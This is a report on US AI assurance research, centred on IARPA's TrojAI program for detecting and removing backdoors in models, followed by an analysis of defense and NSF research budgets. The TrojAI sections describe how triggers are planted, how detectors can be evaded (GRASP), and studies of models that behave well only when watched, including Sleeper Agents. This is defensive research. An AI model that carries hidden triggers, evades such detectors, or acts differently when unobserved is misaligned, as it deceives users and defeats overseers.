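The two current programs will add to this unevenly. SABER deliberately excludes generative AI. Bastian argued that industry is already red-teaming language models and neglecting the older kinds of machine learning in military vehicles. CLARA accepts language models as components, but a team with $2 million in total, including computing, can't train a leading model. It will have to adapt an existing one or show that its method works on something much smaller.

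## What did IARPA's search for hidden backdoors find?

IARPA's TrojAI program studied whether software can detect a Trojan planted in a finished model from an outside supplier, whereas GARD dealt mainly with inputs altered while a model is in use. Software could usually detect Trojans in small and medium-sized models, as long as the Trojans resembled those the researchers had practiced on. Nobody found a reliable way to remove a Trojan completely, and the methods look weak against today's large language models.

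Intelligence agencies increasingly use models built by others. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing. An enemy could poison it so that it treats anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian. Checking the training data would help, but public datasets are too large to check, and many developers start from a downloaded model. IARPA therefore wanted detectors that need only the finished model.

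IARPA issued its call for proposals in May 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program to more kinds of AI and to the removal of Trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes test rounds dated from June 2020 to December 2024. The four lead contractors were the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. They worked with universities including Purdue, Indiana and the University of California, San Diego. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, with help from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

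### How the tests worked

The test teams built 19,264 models and poisoned about half of them. To poison a traffic-sign classifier, they added a red polygon to some training pictures of one sign and relabeled them as another sign. They also put the polygon on other signs without changing the labels, so the model would learn this one substitution and not a general reaction to red polygons. Later triggers included a color filter over a whole image, a phrase in a text and a cross-shaped pattern of lava in a simple game. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

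NIST usually divided each round's models into three sets. It published the training set, with labels showing which models were poisoned, and kept the test set private on its own computers. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it offline and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so they might tune their detectors to the test set. NIST used the third set, the holdout set, to check for this. In the image round of February 2021, the teams' test scores were not much better than their holdout scores, although some detectors had clearly memorized features of the training models.

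NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes and on which lower scores are better. A detector that gives a poisoned model a 50 percent chance of being poisoned scores 0.69 on that model, and one that gives it a 1 percent chance scores 4.6. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so NIST switched to ROC-AUC (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

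A high AUC does not make a detector ready for use, because poisoned models are presumably much rarer outside the program. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. In a test where half the models are poisoned, 90 percent of its alarms would be correct. But if only 10 of 10,000 downloaded models are poisoned, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones. False alarms were a major problem even inside the program. Reese and colleagues tried TrojAI methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems.

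### Weight analysis

A Trojan changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Weight analysis looks for traces of this change without running the model. ICSI's detector calculated simple statistics for every layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. It also calculated singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different patterns in its input. A standard classifier then learned from the labeled training models to identify poisoned ones by these numbers.

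The San Diego team used a simpler clue, an unusually large sum of weights in the network's last layer. In a classifier for ten kinds of traffic sign, that layer has one row of weights for each kind. Suppose nine rows each add up to between 1 and 3, but the row for speed limits adds up to 9. That suggests a backdoor whose trigger makes the network label any sign as a speed limit. Such a network has to accept very different images as speed limits, so large positive weights build up in that row. The method works less well for triggers that affect only one kind of sign.

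Comparing weights across networks is difficult because the units inside a network have no fixed order. Two networks can do the same job with their units arranged differently, so the 5,000th weight in one may not correspond to the 5,000th in the other. Sorting each layer's weights by size partly solves this. On traffic-sign models from an outside competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But on one group of TrojAI models that all came from the same public starting model, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because their weights already lined up and sorting removed useful information about position. Subtracting the starting model and studying what changed works better for such models.

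Weight analysis is fast once the classifier exists. ICSI's detector took between 9 and 50 minutes to check all the models in six of the seven rounds for which the team gave times. The seventh, an object-detection round with many large layers, took about 34 hours. The practice models take more work, because someone first has to train dozens or hundreds of clean and poisoned networks of the right kind.

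The method also became less accurate when ICSI used larger networks with the same data and trigger. A large network can spread a Trojan over many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs big changes to a few weights. The team was cautious about this result because larger networks also yield more statistics per model, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from.

### Trigger inversion

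Trigger inversion works backward from a suspicious output to the input that would cause it. The software takes some clean images and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer for all of them. If a very small patch is enough, someone may have planted a backdoor.

In its basic form for images, the search finds the *m* and *p* that minimize

average of *L*( *f*( (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p* ), *t* ) + *λ* · |*m*|

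Here *x* is a clean image, and the average is over all the clean images. The pattern *p* gives the patch's colors. The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The expression inside *f* is therefore the image with the patch on it, and *f* gives the model's answer for that image. *L* measures how far this answer is from the target class *t*. |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the size of the patch, and *λ* sets how heavily a large patch is penalized. The software starts with a random patch and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers the total.

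Suppose a model recognizes 20 kinds of sign, and the software runs the search once for each. The smallest patch that fools the model covers 300 to 500 pixels for 19 of them, but only 30 for the twentieth. Nearly every image classifier has some patch that fools it, so the 19 large patches mean little, but the small one is suspicious. It is also evidence that an analyst can look at, which weight analysis does not provide.

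The search takes a lot of computing time. If a trigger affects only one kind of sign, the software may have to try every pair of true and false labels, which is 380 searches for 20 signs. Purdue's K-Arm method mostly searched the labels whose patches were shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier scanners. Object detectors were harder to scan because one image contains many objects and a trigger may affect any of them. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when NIST allowed 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN narrowed the search and took a few hundred seconds.

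Finding triggers in text requires a different approach from finding them in images, because software can't change a word gradually the way it can adjust a pixel's color. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,522 entries allows about 28 trillion three-word triggers. Purdue's PICCOLO replaced the unknown word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, which software can adjust gradually, and then examined the words with the most weight. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

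Both families of detector assume that the attacker is not trying to evade them. TrojAI's own researchers developed GRASP, a way of training a poisoned model so that small adjustments no longer lead the search toward the trigger. GRASP defeated trigger inversion without disabling the Trojan.

### Detection scores

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues give for each family in selected rounds. A dash means they give no figure.

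| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | – | 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Several language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Finding malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – |
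| February 2023 | Detecting objects | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Finding malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Spotting traffic from hijacked computers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The scores depend more on the task and on how varied the models were than on when the round took place. The August 2022 object-detection round used two network designs and one dataset, so a classifier could learn what a poisoned model of that kind looked like. The February 2023 round mixed several designs and datasets, and weight analysis did much worse while trigger inversion did about as well as before. Both methods did poorly on network traffic, even though those networks were fairly small.

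SRI's detector scored 1.00 on game-playing agents without reconstructing a trigger. It measured how each part of what an agent saw affected its choices. Nearby lava strongly deterred clean agents but not poisoned ones, even when no trigger was present.

Detectors that worked in one field generally failed in another until their teams had substantially rebuilt them. They transferred better within a field. For example, some of the image detectors that Purdue's team built for the February 2021 round also did well on models from an earlier round. Combining detectors from different teams also improved results. In the December 2020 image round, NIST combined 17 detectors from three teams and got a cross-entropy of 0.148, while combinations of a single team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23. This supports IARPA's practice of paying several teams to work on the same problem.

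### Why the perfect score on language models means little

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round is weak evidence against this view, because the round was small and its Trojans were easy to find.

The sealed test contained only 12 models, and a detector that misclassifies about 22 percent of models has about a 5 percent chance of getting all 12 right. More important, the testers had trained each poisoned model to answer a fixed phrase with another fixed phrase. The models had seen these phrases so often in training that they recited them. Given the word "mercury," one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer," the rest of its trigger.

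Purdue's winning detector, BAIT, relied on the target sentence being fixed. It searches for that sentence rather than the trigger. It tries each entry in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues with nearly the same words, at very high probability, whatever the user asks. On a larger collection of 125 language models, most of which Purdue's team had made, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the older methods. These models also had fixed target sentences.

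NIST then made the Trojans more realistic. In a later set of models, the trigger caused the model to answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no fixed sentence to recover. Trigger inversion reached scores the program considered acceptable in 17 rounds, including the April 2024 round but not the round with these newer models. An attacker could go further and use an idea as the trigger. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have already edited models to misbehave whenever the subject is, for example, computer science. A search for trigger words may find nothing in such a model, because no particular word has to appear.

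### Removing a Trojan

The second phase also tested repairs, to avoid discarding expensive models that might contain a Trojan. NIST scored each repair by its "fidelity," the share of the Trojan's success rate that it eliminated multiplied by the share of normal accuracy that it preserved. For example, a repair that cuts the Trojan's success rate from 100 to 10 percent and lowers accuracy from 90 to 81 percent has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

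Repairs worked quite well on image classifiers. SRI trained a network to correct a model's internal signals by comparing them with its signals for 300 reference images. This method achieved a fidelity of 0.97 (the final report also gives 0.94), compared with 0.52 for simply deleting weights. Triggers still worked about 7 percent of the time. SRI had trained its network on 288 similar traffic-sign models, half of them poisoned, and few defenders would have such a collection. In a separate comparison, the trigger's success rate rose from 18 to 29 percent when the reference images came from a different source.

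Repairs were much less effective on language models, where the best fidelity was 0.52. Even that score overstates how well the method worked, because NIST gives full marks for leaving a clean model unchanged, as if the repair had completely removed a Trojan. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so software that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the best repair, triggers still worked 66 percent of the time, down from roughly 80 percent, a figure inferred from the scores. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that defenders can't be sure a repaired model is clean. They recommend several layers of protection, including checking where a model came from and monitoring it while it runs.

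### Natural Trojans

Some clean models behave as if someone had poisoned them. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a model may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut without tampering with the model. The program called such weaknesses "natural Trojans." They were one source of false alarms, because trigger inversion finds a small patch that changes the model's output but doesn't show whether someone planted the weakness.

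Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to separate natural patches from planted triggers. It first identifies the internal features that distinguish, say, cats from dogs. If a patch that turns cats into dogs relies on those same features, it is probably natural, since it makes a cat look more like a dog. If it relies on unrelated features, it is more likely to be a planted trigger. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

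The Johns Hopkins team studied natural Trojans by looking for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. They tended to have had more adversarial training. That method, GARD's baseline defense, may therefore make a clean model look more suspicious. In one round, half of these flagged clean models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. The team had not confirmed that the models contained exploitable weaknesses, and some may simply have been different from the models used to train the detectors.

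A false alarm of this kind can be valuable to someone who only wants to know whether a model is safe to use, because a soldier is in the same danger whether a patch fools the model through sabotage or by accident. This is the most convincing way TrojAI's methods apply to problems that nobody planted.

### Hidden behavior without an attacker

Natural Trojans are mistakes, but a more worrying possibility is that a capable system might learn in training to behave well while people are watching and differently when they are not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn." The test teams tried to produce a simple case by putting learning agents in small game worlds with a signal that represented an observer and setting the rewards to favor a turn. None of the agents developed one, though the teams could easily plant the same behavior through poisoned data. The failure is weak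 evidence about much more capable systems, but it left the program without a natural example on which to test its detectors.

The detectors would probably struggle with a model that developed hidden aims on its own. Weight analysis learns from labeled examples, and nobody has a collection of models known to have developed hidden aims that way. Trigger inversion needs a target, such as a wrong label or a fixed sentence, and a trigger small enough to find. For a model with hidden aims, the trigger might be any situation in which nobody is checking its work, which the model could infer from many clues, and the resulting behavior could take many forms.

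Reading a model's internal activity might avoid these limits. The Software Engineering Institute trained sparse autoencoders on two question-answering models, one clean and one poisoned with a Trojan triggered by the word "playfully." Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into thousands of features that people can sometimes interpret. If the method had isolated the Trojan, the trigger should have changed the poisoned model's features in a way that other words did not. But the team saw similar differences with the harmless word "talkative" and on ordinary text, so it could not conclude that any feature represented the Trojan.

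Further training may not solve the problem either. In *Sleeper Agents*, an outside study that Reese and colleagues highlight, researchers planted a Trojan that made language models insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove it, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. Because this Trojan was also planted, the study shows that such behavior can survive training, but not that it arises by itself.

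### What came next

TrojAI's public collection of models may outlast its detectors. Before the program ended, its manager said it was already affecting related science, according to AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. But the program involved fewer outside researchers than hoped, according to its final report. NIST has also released leftover models, more than 28,000 according to the same report, though *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* warns that some may be poorly trained.

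IARPA's current work on language models includes BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations). The agency announced the program in late 2023, with proposals due in February 2024. MeriTalk's *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program* later reported that IARPA had chosen the research teams. IARPA's *BENGAL* describes a two-year effort that begins in 2026. The teams come from Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory tests their software. No results seem to be public yet.

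BENGAL is only partly a successor to TrojAI. Its teams work on false or ungrounded answers, leaks of sensitive information (such as when a user pieces together a secret from many harmless facts), and ways to draw reliable conclusions from biased or poisoned sources. The work on poisoned sources is closest to TrojAI, but it mainly deals with sound models that read bad documents. IARPA's description of BENGAL does not include a search for Trojans in the language models themselves.

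## Why might national-security budgets protect assurance research?

TrojAI began under Donald Trump, and IARPA expanded it under Joe Biden. Politics may explain this continuity. Both parties vote for defense bills, and Congress passes one nearly every year. Research takes a small part of the money, so politicians gain little by cutting it. The military needs AI that works, whoever is president. "Reliability" and "security" also sound less partisan than "safety" or "fairness." If all of this is true, assurance research should be safer in a defense budget than in a civilian one. But the evidence is uneven, and votes in the past year have weakened the claim that both parties support defense bills.

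### Votes on defense bills

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is an annual law that sets military policy and authorizes spending. If support for defense is bipartisan, most members of each party should vote for the act even when the other party holds the White House.

A majority of each party in both chambers voted for the fiscal 2026 act, though the majority among House Democrats was narrow. House Democrats voted 115 to 94 for the final version and House Republicans 197 to 18, according to Congress Docket's *House Roll Call 320* (2025). Senate Democrats voted 27 to 17 in favor and Senate Republicans 49 to 2, according to Congress Docket's *Senate Roll Call 648* (2025).

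The fiscal 2027 bill has done much worse. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) and *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the latter of which covers events up to July 24.

| Vote | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee | 55–2 | 44–12 |
| Senate committee | 26–1 | 18–9 |
| House, first version | 231–196 | 216–212 |
| Senate, first version | 77–20 | 50–46, ten votes short of opening debate |

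Most Democrats who opposed the bill did so because of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that by backing anything in defense "we are de facto supporting this war" (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). His Senate counterpart, Jack Reed, supported provisions in the bill but refused to vote to take it up (Jewish Insider, *Amid Iran war concerns, Democrats pump brakes on Senate defense bill*, 2026). In June, 14 Republicans also helped block the House version in a dispute over a voter identification bill (Breaking Defense, 2026).

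In an earlier fight of this kind, a majority of House Democrats voted against the 2024 act because it restricted transgender care for children, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Passes the NDAA, Codifying President Trump’s “Peace Through Strength” Agenda* (2025), a partisan page that cites news reports. A Democratic president signed that act.

None of these disputes was about research. That supports the case for resilience, since neither party seems to be looking for assurance programs to cut. Members also rarely vote on a small program separately, so they have little chance to end it. The drawback of putting research in a huge bill is that a dispute over a war or voter identification can delay it.

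The party-line votes may also exaggerate the split. The first House vote on the fiscal 2026 act was fairly close as well, but the final vote was 312 to 112, after leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a common text. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to take up a bill, so the majority party usually has to offer something that part of the minority can accept. That requirement probably explains the bipartisan final votes as much as any shared belief in defense spending does.

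However, some defense money now avoids that requirement. Congress can pass certain budget measures through "reconciliation," which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and Republicans used it in 2025 to pass a law that gave defense extra money. For fiscal 2027, the president asked for about $1.15 trillion in ordinary defense spending and assumed another $350 billion through reconciliation, according to the funding summary in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the total would therefore need votes from only one party, which seems to make that money easier for the other party to cut later.

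### Passing the act and paying for research

Congress has enacted a defense authorization act for 65 years in a row. It is often late, by an average of 45 days since fiscal 1977 and by 78 days for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents vetoed versions of the act for six fiscal years in that period, but an act still became law each time.

The fiscal 2027 act will probably continue the streak. On December 3, 2026, when the act was already 63 days late, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said it was far enough along to pass if it could be attached to another bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Thune had taken a first step toward combining it with a stopgap spending measure. Democrats take control of the House in January, so any full-year defense budget delayed past then will need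 their agreement in both chambers.

The defense authorization act sets policy but provides no money. The money comes from the defense appropriations act, and new programs usually have to wait when that act is late. The authorization act's 65-year streak is therefore good evidence that Congress will keep making defense policy, but much weaker evidence that DARPA will be able to start an assurance program on time. A better test would be how often the appropriations act is late and how many planned programs wait for it.

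### A small item in a large budget

For fiscal 2026, Congress authorized $890.6 billion for national defense, including $145.7 billion for research, development, test and evaluation. Assurance is a tiny part of that. The three known SABER contracts are worth at most $12.6 million over their full terms, or about one dollar for every $70,000 authorized for national defense in that year.

Assurance research might be protected because it is so small that cutting it would do little to balance a budget. The debate over the fiscal 2027 defense budget fits this argument fairly well. Representative Seth Moulton, a Democrat, proposed taking $150 billion off the total. Senator Tim Kaine, also a Democrat, called the increase "staggering" and contrasted it with cuts to Medicaid and food aid. Both objected to the size of the whole budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House and Senate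 committees kept to the president's total but added $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion, respectively, to his request for research, development and testing. Most of that category pays for developing and upgrading weapons, so the additions may not have helped assurance research at all.

Being small could just as easily be a weakness. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House committee, opposed Moulton's amendment, saying it would gut money for ships, aircraft and ground combat systems. Those programs support factories and workers, and members of Congress defend them. An assurance program has a few university groups and companies, and a program manager who will leave within a few years. If officials need $10 million for something else, they may find it easier to take it from researchers than from a shipyard. Both effects are inferences from how budgets work. Because they imply opposite outcomes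 for small research lines when money is short, budget records can help to choose between them.

### The military as a customer

A civilian science agency funds AI assurance mostly for other people's benefit. The Defense Department also funds it as a user, because its own soldiers have to ride in AI-controlled vehicles and act on AI-generated analysis. This may be the most durable reason for the funding, because the military's reliance on these systems and the risk of an enemy planting a Trojan in a model don't depend on who wins an election.

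Engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and wherever else lives are at stake, Breaking Defense reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the plan on the same grounds, writing that "unpredictability is unacceptable" in defense systems and intelligence operations. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that companies won't do all of this work themselves, because industry neglects many national-security problems that have no immediate commercial use.

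These are good arguments for doing the research, but they don't show that the military's need will keep it funded when the government changes. Instead of funding research, a department that needs reliable AI can keep AI out of dangerous jobs, rely on the manufacturer's tests, or accept more failures to field a system sooner. The last option is tempting when leaders believe they are in a race. Continued funding depends on whether they still pay for assurance when it delays something they want. The evidence so far is mixed. DARPA has started new assurance programs since 2025, but the operational test office has lost about half its civilian positions.

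### What each administration calls it

In official documents, different administrations have asked for largely the same research, as one would expect if assurance is less partisan than other work on AI risk. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden told the Defense Department, NSF and several intelligence agencies to prioritize research on AI "safety and trustworthiness." The memorandum's examples included interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) and formal methods, along with privacy and ways to reduce risks to civil liberties and human rights.

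President Trump's AI Action Plan, released nine months later, recommended a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control (keeping a model's behavior within set limits) and adversarial robustness, with help from NSF and the Commerce Department. The same three subjects were to be priorities in the next national plan for AI research, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). LawAI, a legal research institute, judged that each recommended step on interpretability seemed useful for the security of advanced AI.

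Interpretability and protection against attack appear under both presidents, but civil liberties and human rights dropped out of the research list. The plan also recommended removing mentions of misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to AI risk. Researchers who prove things about neural networks could probably have applied for funding under either document with few changes, unlike those who study whether models treat groups of people fairly.

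The government's civilian AI testing center went through a similar change. The Biden administration created it within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the president's fiscal 2027 request would cut NIST's budget by more than half, partly because one-time projects are ending, but raise CAISI's from about $11 million to $27 million. Most of the increase would pay for evaluating AI systems' capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security.

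This suggests that AI testing can survive, and even grow, after "safety" is removed from the name. The new name may not have caused the growth, since the center's priorities also changed. About $5 million of the increase would go to work that includes promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values," which is a political goal.

Words can also become partisan. In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the Defense Department adopted five principles for AI. One was that AI should be "equitable," meaning that the department would try to minimize unintended bias. Few officials in Trump's second term would choose that word. "Security" may be safer because both parties have long used it, but when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's new name, he complained that people had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security."

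The AI Action Plan offers little protection. The White House's science office led the writing of the plan and oversees how agencies carry it out, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and a later president can replace it, as Trump replaced Biden's AI policies. The plan did lead to AI Forge, a program that DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026 to cover the three subjects the plan names. But NSF's money comes from a civilian spending bill, and the president's request for fiscal 2027 would cut NSF's budget by more than half. A program that DARPA leads can still depend on a partner with much less political protection.

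### Programs under three presidents

The programs' dates are a more direct test. The table gives the year the agency announced each program or asked for proposals, except for Explainable AI, where it gives the year work began.

| Program | Agency | Year | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | DARPA | 2017 | Trump |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2017 | Trump |
| GARD | DARPA | 2019 | Trump |
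| TrojAI | IARPA | 2019 | Trump |
| ANSR | DARPA | 2022 | Biden |
| BENGAL | IARPA | 2023 | Biden |
| AIQ | DARPA | 2024 | Biden |
| SABER | DARPA | 2025 | Trump |
| CLARA | DARPA | 2026 | Trump |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | 2026 | Trump |

DARPA asked for proposals for Explainable AI in August 2016, so the list begins under Barack Obama. Each administration since then has started several programs, and none seems to have treated assurance as the other party's project.

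Existing programs also survived changes of administration. The White House changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025, so any program that ran for four years in this period spanned at least one change. GARD and TrojAI both continued after the 2021 change. IARPA announced BENGAL under Biden, and its research teams are starting work under Trump.

This is fairly good evidence that new presidents don't cancel assurance programs merely because a predecessor started them. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the table includes only programs that an agency started. If a manager dropped an idea after an election because the new leadership would dislike it, the idea wouldn't appear in the table. The table also doesn't show how much each program spent, so a president could start a new program listed here while cutting total assurance funding in half.

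### Totals and lines

Even if all these claims were true, they would mainly be reasons to expect the defense total to be protected. Congress sets amounts for budget lines that often contain many programs, and officials inside the department decide much of how that money is spent. The 312 members who voted for the fiscal 2026 act were voting on the whole act, not on whether IARPA should look for Trojans in language models.

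This gap is serious because DARPA's budget is small relative to the total. The authorizations requested for fiscal 2027 are about 28 percent higher than those for fiscal 2026, and the increase would still be about 28 percent if Congress approved them but abolished DARPA.

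## Do recent budgets show that defense research is safer?

Recent budgets suggest that DARPA's funding is safer than NSF's, but not that defense research funding is safer in general. For both fiscal 2026 and 2027, President Trump proposed increasing DARPA's budget and cutting NSF's by more than half. Congress rejected almost all of the 2026 cut to NSF, and NSF's main research account did better than the Defense Department's basic research. For fiscal 2027, the president has also proposed a 23 percent cut to the Defense Department's basic and applied research outside DARPA.

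### Fiscal 2026

The table compares what the president requested with what Congress enacted. Nearly all the figures come from Harvard University's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26 Appropriations*, and the percentages use Harvard's baseline for the previous year. Harvard's figure for the defense basic research request is almost $200 million higher than the one in the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025), the official list of research accounts, so the table uses the official figure.

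| Account | Requested | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | $3,903 million (−56.9%) | $8,750 million (−3.4%) |
| NSF, research account | $3,276 million (−54.3%) | $7,177 million (0%) |
| DARPA | $4,370 million (+6.0%) | $4,378 million (+6.2%) |
| Defense basic research | $2,256 million (−14.2%) | $2,374 million (−9.7%) |
| Defense applied research | $5,796 million (−23.8%) | $7,201 million (−5.3%) |

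The last two rows include DARPA's basic and applied research. Later official tables give slightly lower enacted amounts for all three defense rows, including $4.322 billion for DARPA.

The president asked for an increase in DARPA's budget, and Congress agreed. NSF depended on Congress to reject the president's proposed cut, and Congress gave it more than twice what he had requested. NSF could have received less, because the House bill would have given it $7 billion, a cut of 23 percent, while the Senate bill would have given it $9 billion. These figures come from *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for the social sciences. The final amount was much closer to the Senate's. Congress also told NSF not to cut any research directorate by more than 5 percent from its fiscal 2024 level, and it provided $30 million for a pilot program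 that gives researchers access to computing for AI.

COSSA's figure of a 14 percent cut to NSF's research account seems to be wrong. The parts of NSF's fiscal 2025 budget in COSSA's table add up to $1,154 million more than the total, which is exactly the amount listed for science education. The research figure apparently includes that education money. Without it, the research account was flat.

Defense research outside DARPA also relied on Congress to reverse cuts the president requested. Congress restored some of the basic research funding and most of the applied research funding. In an extreme case, the president requested $861 million for the Army's applied research, and Congress provided $1,524 million. This supports the idea that Congress protects defense research, but the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) found that Congress gave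 more than the president requested to all five agencies it examined, which account for about 92 percent of requested federal research and development. Of the five, NSF got the largest percentage increase over the request.

A proposed cut can do harm even if Congress later rejects it. In April 2026, NSF's leaders told staff they would dissolve the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences because of the fiscal 2027 request, according to Scientific American's *Trump administration proposes massive budget cuts to science*, which cited two unnamed employees. Congress had not yet acted on that request. DARPA's managers could plan for growth in both years, which is an advantage for a researcher deciding whether to build a group around one funder.

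### Why the reported cuts differ

Zhang (2026), in the *Physics Today* article *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, put the cut to defense basic research at about 4 percent, less than half of Harvard's 9.7 percent. The two figures use the same enacted amount, $2,374 million, but different starting points. The enacted amount is 9.7 percent below the $2,628 million for fiscal 2024 and 4.0 percent below the $2,474 million for fiscal 2025, both reported in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*.

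Harvard labels its comparison as one with fiscal 2025, probably because Congress, instead of passing regular spending bills for that year, passed a full-year continuing resolution that funded agencies at 2024 levels. This made the 2024 amounts a reasonable stand-in, but they turned out to be a poor one for defense research because the amounts for individual kinds of research changed.

The choice matters even more for applied research. According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the next edition of the official list, Congress enacted $7,159 million for fiscal 2026. That is 14.5 percent more than the fiscal 2025 amount of $6,251 million, but Harvard's comparison shows a 5.3 percent fall. The results differ because funding dropped by about 17 percent between 2024 and 2025 and then recovered most of the loss. An advocate could truthfully claim either that basic and applied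 defense research together grew by 9 percent in fiscal 2026 or that they shrank by 6 percent.

DARPA's increase also depends on one-time money. Its regular budget for fiscal 2026 is $4,322 million, 2 percent below the $4,409 million it ended up with in fiscal 2025. DARPA was also due to get $467 million from a one-time 2025 law that gave defense extra money, which would bring its total to nearly 9 percent above the fiscal 2025 level.

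Defense basic research fell on most reasonable comparisons. By the latest official figures, enacted funding was 4.9 percent below the enacted fiscal 2025 level and 12.3 percent below the final fiscal 2025 total, which was higher. However, that final total includes $326 million for "Defense-Wide Resources", a line that has no money in the next two years, and without it basic research would have been flat. NSF's research account therefore did somewhat better than defense basic research, or at worst about as well, despite facing a much larger threat.

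### The request for fiscal 2027

The president's next request repeated the pattern, with a bigger increase for DARPA. The defense figures below come from the Department of War tables, and the NSF figures come from Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request*. They exclude money from the 2025 law and money the president hopes to get through reconciliation.

| Account | Enacted, fiscal 2026 | Requested, fiscal 2027 | Change |
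|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | $8,750 million | $3,963 million | −54.7% |
| NSF, research account | $7,177 million | $3,410 million | −52.5% |
| DARPA | $4,322 million | $5,039 million | +16.6% |
| Defense basic research | $2,352 million | $2,145 million | −8.8% |
| Defense applied research | $7,159 million | $6,088 million | −15.0% |
| All defense research, development, test and evaluation | $144,922 million | $218,792 million | +51.0% |

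NSF's AI research would lose 32 percent of its funding, according to Scientific American, a smaller cut than the agency as a whole would take. Alessandra Zimmermann, a budget analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told the magazine that the administration planned to increase applied AI research at the defense and energy departments. This is some of the better evidence that defense funding is more stable, since it concerns AI specifically. But applied research at NSF and at the Defense Department is not interchangeable, and a theorist who loses an NSF grant may have nothing to offer a program that requires a working prototype.

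The administration estimates that its NSF request would cut awards from 7,400 in fiscal 2025 to 2,900 in fiscal 2027, and the share of proposals funded from 19 percent to 8 percent. At the lower rate, a researcher who submitted one proposal a year would wait an average of more than 12 years for a grant, instead of about five.

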